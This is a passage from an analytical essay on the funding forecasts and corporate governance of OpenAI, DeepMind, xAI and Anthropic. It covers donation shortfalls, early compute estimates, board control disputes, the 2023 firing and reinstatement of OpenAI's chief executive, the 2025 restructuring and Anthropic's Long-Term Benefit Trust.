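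Much of the responsibility lies with Musk, who had chosen the figure and offered to cover any shortfall. Covering it in full would have meant giving OpenAI about $870 million more than it received. He set no schedule, and he stopped his regular payments in 2017 while the founders were arguing over a new structure, so he could say that the project he had promised to fund was changing. But recruits and the public had read that the money was committed and knew nothing of such conditions.

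Altman's forecast in September 2017 was the best of the three. Donors gave $86 million from 2018 through 2020. He also mentioned that Holden, presumably OpenAI director Holden Karnofsky, might offer more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, and suggested $100 million. The accounts show no gift that large, since all donors together gave less. Brockman and Sutskever's forecast of "hundreds of millions" is harder to score because OpenAI turned to investors in 2019 instead of making the effort they had in mind.

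Donations also peaked earlier than the yearly figures suggest. Civic Intelligence notes that the $49.9 million for 2018 includes $20 million that a donor pledged in 2017 but paid in 2018. If that gift is counted in the year it was pledged, donations fell from about $53 million in 2017 to about $30 million in 2018, while spending rose by 80%. Brockman proposed his plan for 900 people at the beginning of 2018, as the donations that would have paid for it were falling.

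In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". At the end of that month it had $18.9 million in cash, which would have lasted less than five months at the 2018 rate of spending. Adding everything donors gave in 2019 and 2020 would have covered only about a year. Altman was probably counting on the first investors in the capped-profit company, whose round closed by March 2019. His forecast may have been sound, but we can't tell because Microsoft invested in July 2019.

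### Where larger sums could come from

Donations could not have matched Google's spending. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that DeepMind's operating expenses had been around $250 million in 2016, excluding computing. That is more than OpenAI's donors gave in nine years.

Karpathy concluded that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla and fund itself with the revenue from self-driving cars. He saw nothing else with the potential to reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade", and he expected that attaching OpenAI to another large company, such as Apple or Amazon, would fail because their cultures were too different. Musk forwarded Karpathy's email to Brockman and Sutskever, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right".

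Unlike Musk's later forecast of 0%, this one made no exception for a dramatic change in resources. It was a claim that OpenAI could not find the resources anywhere else, and it was wrong. Eight years later, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in OpenAI: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Karpathy had used Alphabet's 2016 net income of about $20 billion to illustrate how much Google could afford. OpenAI raised more than five times that amount in one round, without merging into another company.

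Karpathy's claim could still be partly defended, because he used the word "sustainable" and OpenAI was still losing a great deal of money. Both men also had a stake in the answer, since Musk ran Tesla and Karpathy worked there.

Brockman judged the market better. On the same day as Karpathy's email, he wrote that OpenAI had found in its conversations an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". The previous August, he and Sutskever had wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the start if OpenAI became a for-profit company, because they thought the data center alone would cost that much. Zilis suggested to Musk that $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy the two men. Microsoft's first investment was $1 billion, the top of that range.

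OpenAI's founders underestimated how much money their work would eventually use, mainly because of computing. But their private forecasts of donations were about right, and their public ones were far too high. Brockman also foresaw that investors would give much more than donors.

### Computing power

Sutskever explained his reasoning in two emails in the summer of 2017. He wrote that breakthroughs in AI had come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment took longer, researchers found it hard to keep everything in their heads and improve on it, and if it took less time, they would use a bigger model. He concluded that the computing power a laboratory could apply to one experiment in about ten days limited what its researchers could discover.

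Until shortly before Sutskever wrote, nobody could make many graphics processors (GPUs) work together on one experiment. A large cluster let Google run more experiments, but not bigger ones, so a university could still compete. Several groups had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs and run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. Sutskever thought the smallest cluster that could compete was therefore 10 to 100 times larger than before. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he estimated that the research group Google Brain had about 100,000.

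He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, and estimated that over the next year they would cost no more than $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run. After that, hardware spending would need to grow exponentially each year, but OpenAI had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

Sutskever did not show how he reached $10 billion, but he forecast that deep learning hardware would become ten times faster every year for four to five years. He wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI if someone had the right algorithm, and that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years.

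He expected most of the increase in computing power to come from faster chips rather than a larger budget. A $10 billion budget is about 830 times the $12 million cost of OpenAI's next purchase, while four years of tenfold annual improvement would make hardware 10,000 times faster. If prices per chip stayed the same, the larger budget would therefore buy more than eight million times as much computing. Chips have improved a great deal since 2017, but by far less than 10,000-fold in four years. Laboratories that wanted such large experiments had to spend far more money to buy or rent more chips.

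OpenAI's 2018 tax return allows a rough check of Sutskever's estimate for the first year. After subtracting pay, rent, lawyers, travel and the other expenses that Civic Intelligence itemizes, about $31 million remains. Most of it was probably spent on computing, since OpenAI had no other obvious cost of that size. The remainder is about 1.7 times Sutskever's upper bound of $18 million for the year beginning July 2017, though the two periods only partly overlap. He also expected OpenAI to buy its hardware, but all the equipment it owned at the end of 2018 had cost $1.9 million, so it must have rented nearly all the hardware it used.

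The best comparison for current spending is OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion that year, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft therefore received nearly $17 billion in one year, compared with Sutskever's $10 billion in total.

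However, these amounts measure different things. Sutskever estimated the price of hardware, while a customer who rents computing also pays for buildings, electricity and the supplier's profit. Much of the money is also unrelated to building AGI. Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running existing models for customers. A laboratory that trains many models can also spend more than $10 billion in total without spending that much on any one of them.

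Judging the forecast also depends on what counts as AGI, and people disagree about whether any existing system meets OpenAI's definition. Someone might yet show that a cluster costing less than $10 billion was enough. The estimate therefore remains unresolved, although it was a very poor guide to how much money a laboratory would need to test it.

Sutskever's July 2017 email also casts some doubt on OpenAI's later account of what its founders knew. In a March 2024 post, published days after Musk first sued, OpenAI wrote that by early 2017 they all understood they would need "billions of dollars per year". The email describes a budget of under $18 million for the next year and less than $10 billion of hardware in total. Sutskever did expect exponential growth, and the last year or two before AGI could have cost billions. But the clearest early statement that OpenAI needed billions every year,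 starting soon, is Musk's from December 2018.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had watched OpenAI go through all this before they started raising money in 2021, yet their first round of $124 million was close to the $100 million that Altman and Brockman had planned in 2015. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion when it filed its prospectus in October 2026, and still had $131 billion of it. The total is more than 1,100 times the first round. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the founding group of seven had grown into a company of more than 5,000 people.

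That ratio does not measure a forecasting error, because a first round is not a forecast of later ones. Anthropic's revenue projections can be compared with results, but they were made well after its founding era and covered much shorter periods. Anthropic told investors to expect $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a commentary based on public reporting. Mowshowitz gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, up 45% in three months. That implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter, so the projection was about 6% too low. Anthropic already had its first-quarter results when it made the projection, so a small error is to be expected.

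A longer-range forecast was further off, and too pessimistic. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic reportedly told investors not to expect a profitable full year before 2028. It lost more than $8 billion on its operations in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). But in the first half of 2026 it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent, and in the third quarter it had an adjusted operating margin of 11%.

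Measured by cash or operating profit, Anthropic is likely to become profitable in 2026, two years earlier than it forecast. Its net income for the year will almost certainly be negative, because it reported a loss of about $80 billion. Mowshowitz attributes that loss to accounting rules that required the company to revalue its convertible notes when its shares rose in value. A company that is raising money has reason to forecast profits cautiously, because investors who hear a low forecast are less likely to feel misled later. Anthropic's forecast is therefore a different kind of statement from Brockman's hiring plan, and it is only weak evidence that the company's leaders are pessimistic by temperament.

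Anthropic's largest forecast of its own size is in its computing contracts. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) highlights $441 billion in commitments, Almazora reported a compute bill of $518 billion, and Mowshowitz puts the compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The totals presumably differ because they include different contracts. Even the lowest is 44 times what Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI would cost, although it covers several years and includes the cost of serving customers.

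At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year, and its commitments would use up all of its revenue for between six and a half and twelve years. Its leaders must expect it to become several times larger, and Mowshowitz thinks it will need even more computing than it has ordered. OpenAI hired fewer people when Brockman's forecast of 900 proved too high, but Anthropic may still have to pay for much of the computing it has ordered if it grows less than it expects.

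## Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI could raise far more from investors than from donors, but investors usually expect some say in how their money is used. Its leaders therefore had to decide several times between 2015 and 2025 who could overrule whom, and few of their early decisions lasted.

### Five people and a foundation

In a June 2015 message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman suggested a governance board of five people, made up of himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Altman thought that whoever ran the research team "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". Musk replied, "Agree on all".

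By November the plan was for Altman, Musk and Sutskever to sit on a nonprofit's board and elect two outsiders by majority vote. But Musk now thought that paying researchers a nonprofit salary plus shares in Y Combinator's startups confused their incentives, and that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary company controlled by its shareholders, so a charity alongside it could not have overruled it. The founders still set up a nonprofit.

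OpenAI's directors had almost complete power over the nonprofit. Under the bylaws, they were its only members, elected one another, and could remove one another by majority vote without giving a reason. Only they could amend the bylaws. A certificate attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it filed with California's attorney general, "irrevocably dedicated" its property to charitable purposes. An outsider who thought the board was neglecting those purposes would have had to persuade a regulator or a court.

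The form lists three directors in August 2017: Altman, Musk and Christopher Clark, OpenAI's president. The other three people Altman had named in 2015 were not directors. Any two directors could remove the third, so Altman and Musk each needed Clark's vote to remove the other. Brockman and Sutskever, who led the technical work, had no vote.

### The 2017 negotiation

In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and wrote that it might be "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and wrote that OpenAI must remain a nonprofit through the end of 2017, become a for-profit company doing research and hardware in 2018, and later become a government project, which he dated "??". OpenAI announced its for-profit company in March 2019, about 14 months later than he had planned, and has not become a government project.

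On August 11, after OpenAI's software beat the best Dota 2 players, Musk called the victory "the triggering event" for the next step. The founders then spent about six weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares and the job of chief executive. Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60%.

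Musk described the board he wanted in an email that September. Investors in the first round, mainly Musk, would appoint four directors, and the ordinary shareholders would elect three, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". More directors would join as the company found new investors and allies. Once there were 16, Musk's four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

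Musk's own rules made it doubtful that his control would change quickly unless he wanted it to. Adding a director would have required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could have blocked a newcomer. Musk's appointees would have had a majority on a board of seven and lost it on a board of eight, but nobody could have added the eighth director without their help.

On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been "careless" about this. They pointed out that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but they predicted that as the company made real progress toward AGI, he would choose to keep it "despite current intent to the contrary".

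The two men based this forecast on how Musk had negotiated. He had told them that he hated being a chief executive but had to be one so that everyone would know who was in charge. They thought his demands were a better guide to his future conduct than his stated intentions. They also expected the problem to get worse over time. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave, and they replied that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. They proposed choosing a structure in which nobody, however well-intentioned, could become a dictator.

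They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from pressing Musk about control. They also told Altman that they could not understand why he wanted to be chief executive and that his "stated reasons have changed".

Sutskever and Brockman's forecast about Musk cannot be tested, because they never gave him the company. But they had a serious theory of why founders' intentions fail, even when those intentions are sincere. Someone can honestly plan to give up power while it is worth little, then find the plan much less attractive once the power is worth a great deal. The theory applies just as well to Altman, or to Sutskever and Brockman themselves, as it does to Musk. They had their own reasons to prefer a company that Musk did not run, but the rules he proposed for the board support their argument.

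Musk ended the talks the same day. The following January, Brockman wrote to him that moral high ground was OpenAI's "biggest tool", and that to keep it OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit, since its "fiduciary duty should be to humanity". In the same email he said that Altman was working on a new structure for raising money. Brockman's July 2017 plan for a for-profit company was much closer to what OpenAI later did than the January email was. He had sent the plan to two people who seemed to agree with him, whereas the email went to Musk, a donor who had said he would fund only a nonprofit.

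Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI announced that its directors were now Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Brockman and Sutskever, who had written the September letter, held half the seats. Neither had been listed as a director six months earlier.

### The capped-profit company

The for-profit company that OpenAI created in March 2019 was a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners contribute money or work for a share of the returns. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners, so the nonprofit's board could overrule everyone who had a financial interest in the company.

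The board had eight members by then, one more than the original bylaws allowed. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman worked for the company. Altman was its chief executive, so OpenAI had dropped his 2015 idea of keeping whoever ran the team off the board. The other five were Karnofsky, Hoffman, Zilis, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, and the technology executive Tasha McCauley. OpenAI said that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and that directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts.

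The amount the nonprofit received under the 100-fold ceiling on first-round returns would depend on how successful the company was. If one first-round investor put in $10 million and nobody else had a claim on the returns, the investor would receive everything up to $1 billion, or 100 times the investment, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. A total payout of $500 million would all go to the investor, while a payout of $10 billion would give the investor $1 billion and the nonprofit $9 billion. The real OpenAI had many investors and employees, and it negotiated their ceilings one by one.

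Once investors' returns reached the ceiling, they would have gained nothing from further profit and had no financial reason to object if the board gave up profit for safety. But returns would have reached the ceiling only after an extraordinary success, so for most of OpenAI's life investors still gained from every extra dollar of profit.

The day after the announcement, the machine learning researcher Irpan described critics' concerns in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*. Critics asked what would stop OpenAI from moving further toward profit if it could restructure once, and how anyone knew that "the 100x figure won't change to 1000x later on". Irpan was not especially alarmed, and thought OpenAI's plan made sense for people who believed AGI might come soon and would take a lot of money to build.

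In 2023 *The Economist* reported that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the ceiling on investors' returns would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold ceiling would have passed 1,000-fold in about 13 years. OpenAI had said publicly in 2019 that it expected lower multiples for later investors and that it might update its implementation "as the world changes".

### Open Philanthropy's seat

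Karnofsky was on the board because Open Philanthropy had decided in 2017 to give OpenAI $30 million, nearly as much as Musk gave in total. In its published explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefits to come from "our partnership with OpenAI, rather than simply from contributing funding". It hoped to influence how OpenAI approached safety and governance. It had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis at the launch on distributing AI widely. By 2017 it knew of no clear disagreements, but wrote that it would not be surprised if new ones arose.

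Open Philanthropy was also close to some of the people it was funding. It disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. These ties could have made a partnership easier and impartial judgment of OpenAI harder. In 2021, after the Amodeis had founded Anthropic, Karnofsky left OpenAI's board, citing a potential conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had worked for him at Open Philanthropy, became a director that year.

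Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2023. He said that faster progress in AI was bad, all else being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he called the claim that OpenAI had been a negative force "highly debatable", and said that much of the point of the grant had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. Open Philanthropy did get that role, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell what Karnofsky changed, since a director's influence may consist of raising a subject that the others would have neglected.

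### November 2023

In June 2023 Altman said at a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI's board could fire him, and that he thought this was important. The board fired him on November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

The board had six members by then: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. The last four voted to dismiss Altman, and they needed all four votes for a majority. Sutskever's vote was therefore pivotal, although Musk had assured him six years earlier, in September 2017, that there was "basically never a real hardcore battle where an individual board vote is pivotal".

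The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no investor could veto its decision. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Sutskever signed their letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Four days after removing Altman, the board agreed to take him back, and most of the four directors who had voted against him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Only D'Angelo stayed, alongside two new directors, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

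Musk was therefore right about the power of leaving. Sutskever and Brockman were wrong to expect the company to become more important than the people in it. Without its employees, OpenAI would have been worth very little to investors or to the mission, and everyone on the board knew it. The rest of Sutskever and Brockman's theory is harder to apply to Altman. He did not control the board or own a large stake, whereas Musk would have done both, and hundreds of people who could have stayed without Altman chose not to.

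Another explanation is that these particular directors handled the dismissal badly. They gave employees and investors little warning or explanation. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review later found that they had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's technology. A board that had prepared its case and lined up a respected successor might have succeeded. But it would still have had to persuade the staff, a need that the nonprofit's legal documents did not mention.

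In November 2023, Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, was one of the four directors who removed OpenAI's chief executive, who was reinstated four days later. Critics of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI have cited these events as proof that the influence it paid for was worth little. That judges the 2017 decision too harshly, since hardly anyone could have foreseen the events, and Toner's seat did give her a say in removing the chief executive. But if the grant was meant to secure lasting influence over OpenAI's governance, the forecast failed when Toner left the board in 2023.

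### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's leaders soon proposed ending the nonprofit's control over the business. In a 2024 paper quoted by 80,000 Hours, Rose Chan Loui, who heads UCLA's center for nonprofit law, and two colleagues wrote that protecting the charity's interests was "likely to be a heroic task", given how much money there was to be made.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The resulting structure would have resembled the one Musk preferred in 2015, a company with a parallel nonprofit, but by then he was suing to stop the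 change.

In May 2025, after Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) said it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. In September, Taylor (2025) said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit would also receive a stake worth more than $100 billion.

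OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of these shareholders now have ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

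The Foundation has 26% of the company's shares, but the holders of the other 74% cannot outvote it on the choice of directors because it holds special Class N shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone can appoint directors, and can also remove them, for as long as it holds those shares. The agreement describes only the power to appoint as "sole", so someone else might share the power to remove. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell a material part of its assets, or, with some exceptions, to create other shares that carry a vote on directors.

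The two attorneys general obtained further conditions on safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can stop a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a board member.

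These protections depend on the Foundation's board choosing to keep them, because it can give up the Class N shares. It would presumably have to tell Bonta's office 21 days beforehand, as it must before consenting to a change of control or mission, but the agreement does not require his permission. Bonta reserved all his legal rights, so he could go to court during those 21 days.

### The same mission by other means

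OpenAI's defense is that it changed its structure to serve the same mission. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and remained one, "dedicated to that same mission" of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. He said the Foundation now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". OpenAI can also point out that in 2019 it called its structure an implementation that might change and said its commitment to the mission would not.

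The formal wording of the mission did change. The 2015 certificate did not mention AGI. It said OpenAI's specific purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution" of AI technology, which it would seek to open-source for the public benefit "when applicable". The aim of benefiting the public has remained throughout, and is probably what most people mean by the mission. But that aim is so broad that OpenAI could have kept to it under almost any structure, including the one the attorneys general rejected. Comparing the nonprofit's powers before and after the restructuring is more useful.

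| Question | Capped-profit company | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people who run the company? | The nonprofit's board | The Foundation's board |
| Who owns returns above investors' ceilings? | The nonprofit | Nobody, as there are no ceilings |
| What else does the nonprofit receive? | Nothing guaranteed | 26% of the shares at closing, and a warrant |
| Who may sit on the board? | Directors with financial stakes must be a minority | Most company directors must be independent, in that board's own judgment |
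| Who can stop a release on safety grounds? | The nonprofit's board, and from 2024 its safety committee | The same committee, with notice to California if its powers change |
| Who decides whether OpenAI has built AGI? | The nonprofit's board | An independent panel must verify it |

The last row matters because OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft did not cover AGI. The nonprofit's board could therefore have cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, from new technology by deciding that OpenAI had built AGI. Under the new terms, Microsoft has access through 2032, including to models that the panel has verified as AGI (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*).

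The nonprofit also never regained ownership of the technology, which Altman had wanted a foundation to own. Instead, the company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Ownership would also have let the Foundation stop the company from using the technology.

Whether the Foundation gained or lost financially depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. In the earlier example with one $10 million investor, a payout of $500 million would give the nonprofit nothing under the capped structure and $130 million with 26% of the shares. A payout of $10 billion would give it $9 billion under the capped structure and $2.6 billion with the shares. The capped structure is better for the nonprofit when the payout is above about $1.35 billion. The warrant would narrow the gap, while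 issuing shares to new investors could widen it.

Taylor is therefore right that the nonprofit now has resources it might otherwise have waited decades for or never received. Its stake was worth nearly a thousand times everything donors had ever given it. However, the nonprofit gave up the most in the case where OpenAI succeeds overwhelmingly, which is the case the ceiling was meant for. In 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees.

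Altman said in May 2025 that the ceiling had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. If he was right that no company would make such enormous profits, investors would have lost little by keeping the ceiling. But investors' gains could plausibly have reached it. The Foundation's stake implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025. A 2019 investor whose share had not been diluted would already have made a 100-fold gain if OpenAI had been worth $5 billion or less when they invested. A simpler structure has other advantages, such as making it easier to sell shares to the public.

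### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation's powers are useful only if its directors are willing to overrule the company, and most of them also sit on the company's board. At first, all eight Foundation directors except Kolter sat on both boards. In July 2026 the Foundation appointed two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. On September 9 it added Christiano to its own board and safety committee. He had left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Like Kolter, he became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

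Delaware had required that, within a year, the Foundation have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. Christiano's appointment met that requirement several weeks before the deadline. California's agreement said that within a year "at least one current NFP director", besides Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. "Current" could mean someone who was already a director when the agreement was made. If so, one of those directors had to leave the company's board, and none did. It could also mean anyone who was a director by the deadline, which would include Christiano. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics a year after the agreement, counts the condition as met, though only "just barely".

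The same review raises a different concern about independence. It says documents from Musk's lawsuit showed that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring. Companies often do business with firms their directors have invested in, and this is not necessarily improper if the directors disclose their interest and leave the decision to others. But OpenAI counts D'Angelo, who sits on the safety committee, as an independent director, so it is reasonable to ask how closely anyone checks directors' independence.

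Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, said in the *Tech Policy Press* article on who can stop an AI company that the 2025 settlement protected the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals. She also said that for directors on both boards it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", and that outsiders could not easily tell how well the arrangement worked because OpenAI did not have to publish much about it.

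Stokel-Walker reported that Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on an ordinary model release after an internal group assesses the risks. The safety committee can overrule that decision. Inside Philanthropy listed D'Angelo and the retired general Paul Nakasone as members of the committee. Both also sit on the company's board, but they are supposed to ignore its profits when deciding on safety matters.

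Kolter and Christiano have much less power over other decisions. By October 2026, the Foundation's board had 11 members, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. If those nine had approved a plan for the company, Kolter and Christiano would have had to persuade four of them to vote against it as Foundation directors to reach a majority of six.

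## Who controls DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI began as a charity and had to bring in investors later, which might explain why its founders' plans for control changed so often. DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have had shareholders from the start. Their founders also wanted something besides profit to guide the work, so DeepMind's founders made a contract with the company that bought them, Musk made xAI a benefit corporation, and Anthropic's founders set up a trust.

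### DeepMind's contract with Google

According to *DeepMind and Google*, a report in the magazine *1843*, DeepMind raised £2 million from its early backers, including £1.4 million from Thiel, and Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million. Other estimates of the price range from $400 million to $650 million. The sale gave DeepMind a steady income and access to Google's computing power.

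The founders wanted limits on Google in return. Hassabis said in a 2015 interview that Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence work, but this promise gave the founders no vote if Google changed its mind. According to 9to5Google's summary of the *1843* article, the two companies also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale that stopped Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. An ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created".

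9to5Google's view that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing seems optimistic. The board's main power would begin only once AGI existed and someone had decided that it did. Google and DeepMind never revealed who sat on the board, although all three founders were rumored to be members. Google owned DeepMind after the sale, so unless the founders had also signed as individuals, only a company that Google controlled could enforce the agreement against Google.

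The founders evidently wanted more protection than this, because they kept negotiating for a more independent structure. They proposed a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Neither idea made financial sense for Google, which had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses. By Karpathy's figures, DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses were about half that price, excluding computing costs.

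Singh also reported that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. It is unclear whether this board replaced the one from 2014, which was meant to keep AGI out of Google's sole control.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of both. The merger ended any realistic chance of legal independence, because a spinout would now have taken away the researchers who built the models for Google's own products. It also gave Hassabis far more people and computing power. If the founders wanted to direct the research, Hassabis at least got that, but they failed if they wanted someone outside Google to be able to overrule it. No body with that power is publicly known to exist.

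DeepMind's founders had no nonprofit to convert or donors to disappoint, but like OpenAI's founders, they needed more money than they could raise on their own terms. They asked for independence after they had come to depend on the company funding them. Their strongest threat would have been to leave together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, but as far as outsiders know, they never made that threat.

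### xAI's fourteen months as a benefit corporation

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a for-profit benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment. This is nearly identical to the general definition of a public benefit in Nevada's statute, so it is poor evidence of what Musk had in mind. Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of xAI's compliance and a published report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

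xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation by May 9, 2024, about 14 months after it was incorporated, according to Nevada records that CNBC obtained in 2025. Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its public mission for profit, was still before a California court at the time.

The timing is embarrassing for Musk, but the two cases differ. He had given money to a charity, whereas xAI's investors bought shares in a for-profit company, and nobody has shown that he promised them it would remain a benefit corporation. By the standard applied to OpenAI's founders, the status was an intention that he dropped. However, xAI did not announce the change, so anyone reassured by the status in 2023 had no easy way to learn that xAI had given it up.

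xAI then disappeared into Musk's other businesses. It merged with his social media platform X in March 2025, as Social Media Today reported. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired it, creating a company valued at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The aim was to launch data centers into space, Berg (2026) reported in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*. SpaceX's public offering that summer concentrated power with Musk, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026).

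In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman predicted that if Musk controlled a company close to AGI, he would choose to keep that control. xAI is the closest thing to a test of their forecast, and Musk has kept control of it through two mergers and a share listing. The test is weak, however, because he is not known to have said that his control of xAI would fade, as he told OpenAI's founders his control of their company quickly would.

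### The trust that Anthropic announced

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI under its capped-profit structure, and they planned their own structure in more detail. The documents for their first funding round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Lawyers then looked for weaknesses in the design, and in September 2023 the company announced the result as the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

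Anthropic said that being a public benefit corporation was not enough because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue such a company's directors. The public could not hold a director accountable for neglecting its interests. Anthropic therefore made the trust a new kind of shareholder, with special stock called Class T. It expected the trust to stay out of ordinary business and intervene only in rare decisions with very large consequences, for example by making sure that the company's leaders checked new models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first.

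Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, according to an article by lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Trustees can ask the company for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, but the company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

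The trust's purpose is the same as the company's, so the wording change Willison found in Anthropic's certificates also affects the trustees. The later phrase, "the long term benefit of humanity", suits a body concerned with distant and extreme risks. It is also so broad that it would be very hard to show that trustees had neglected their duty.

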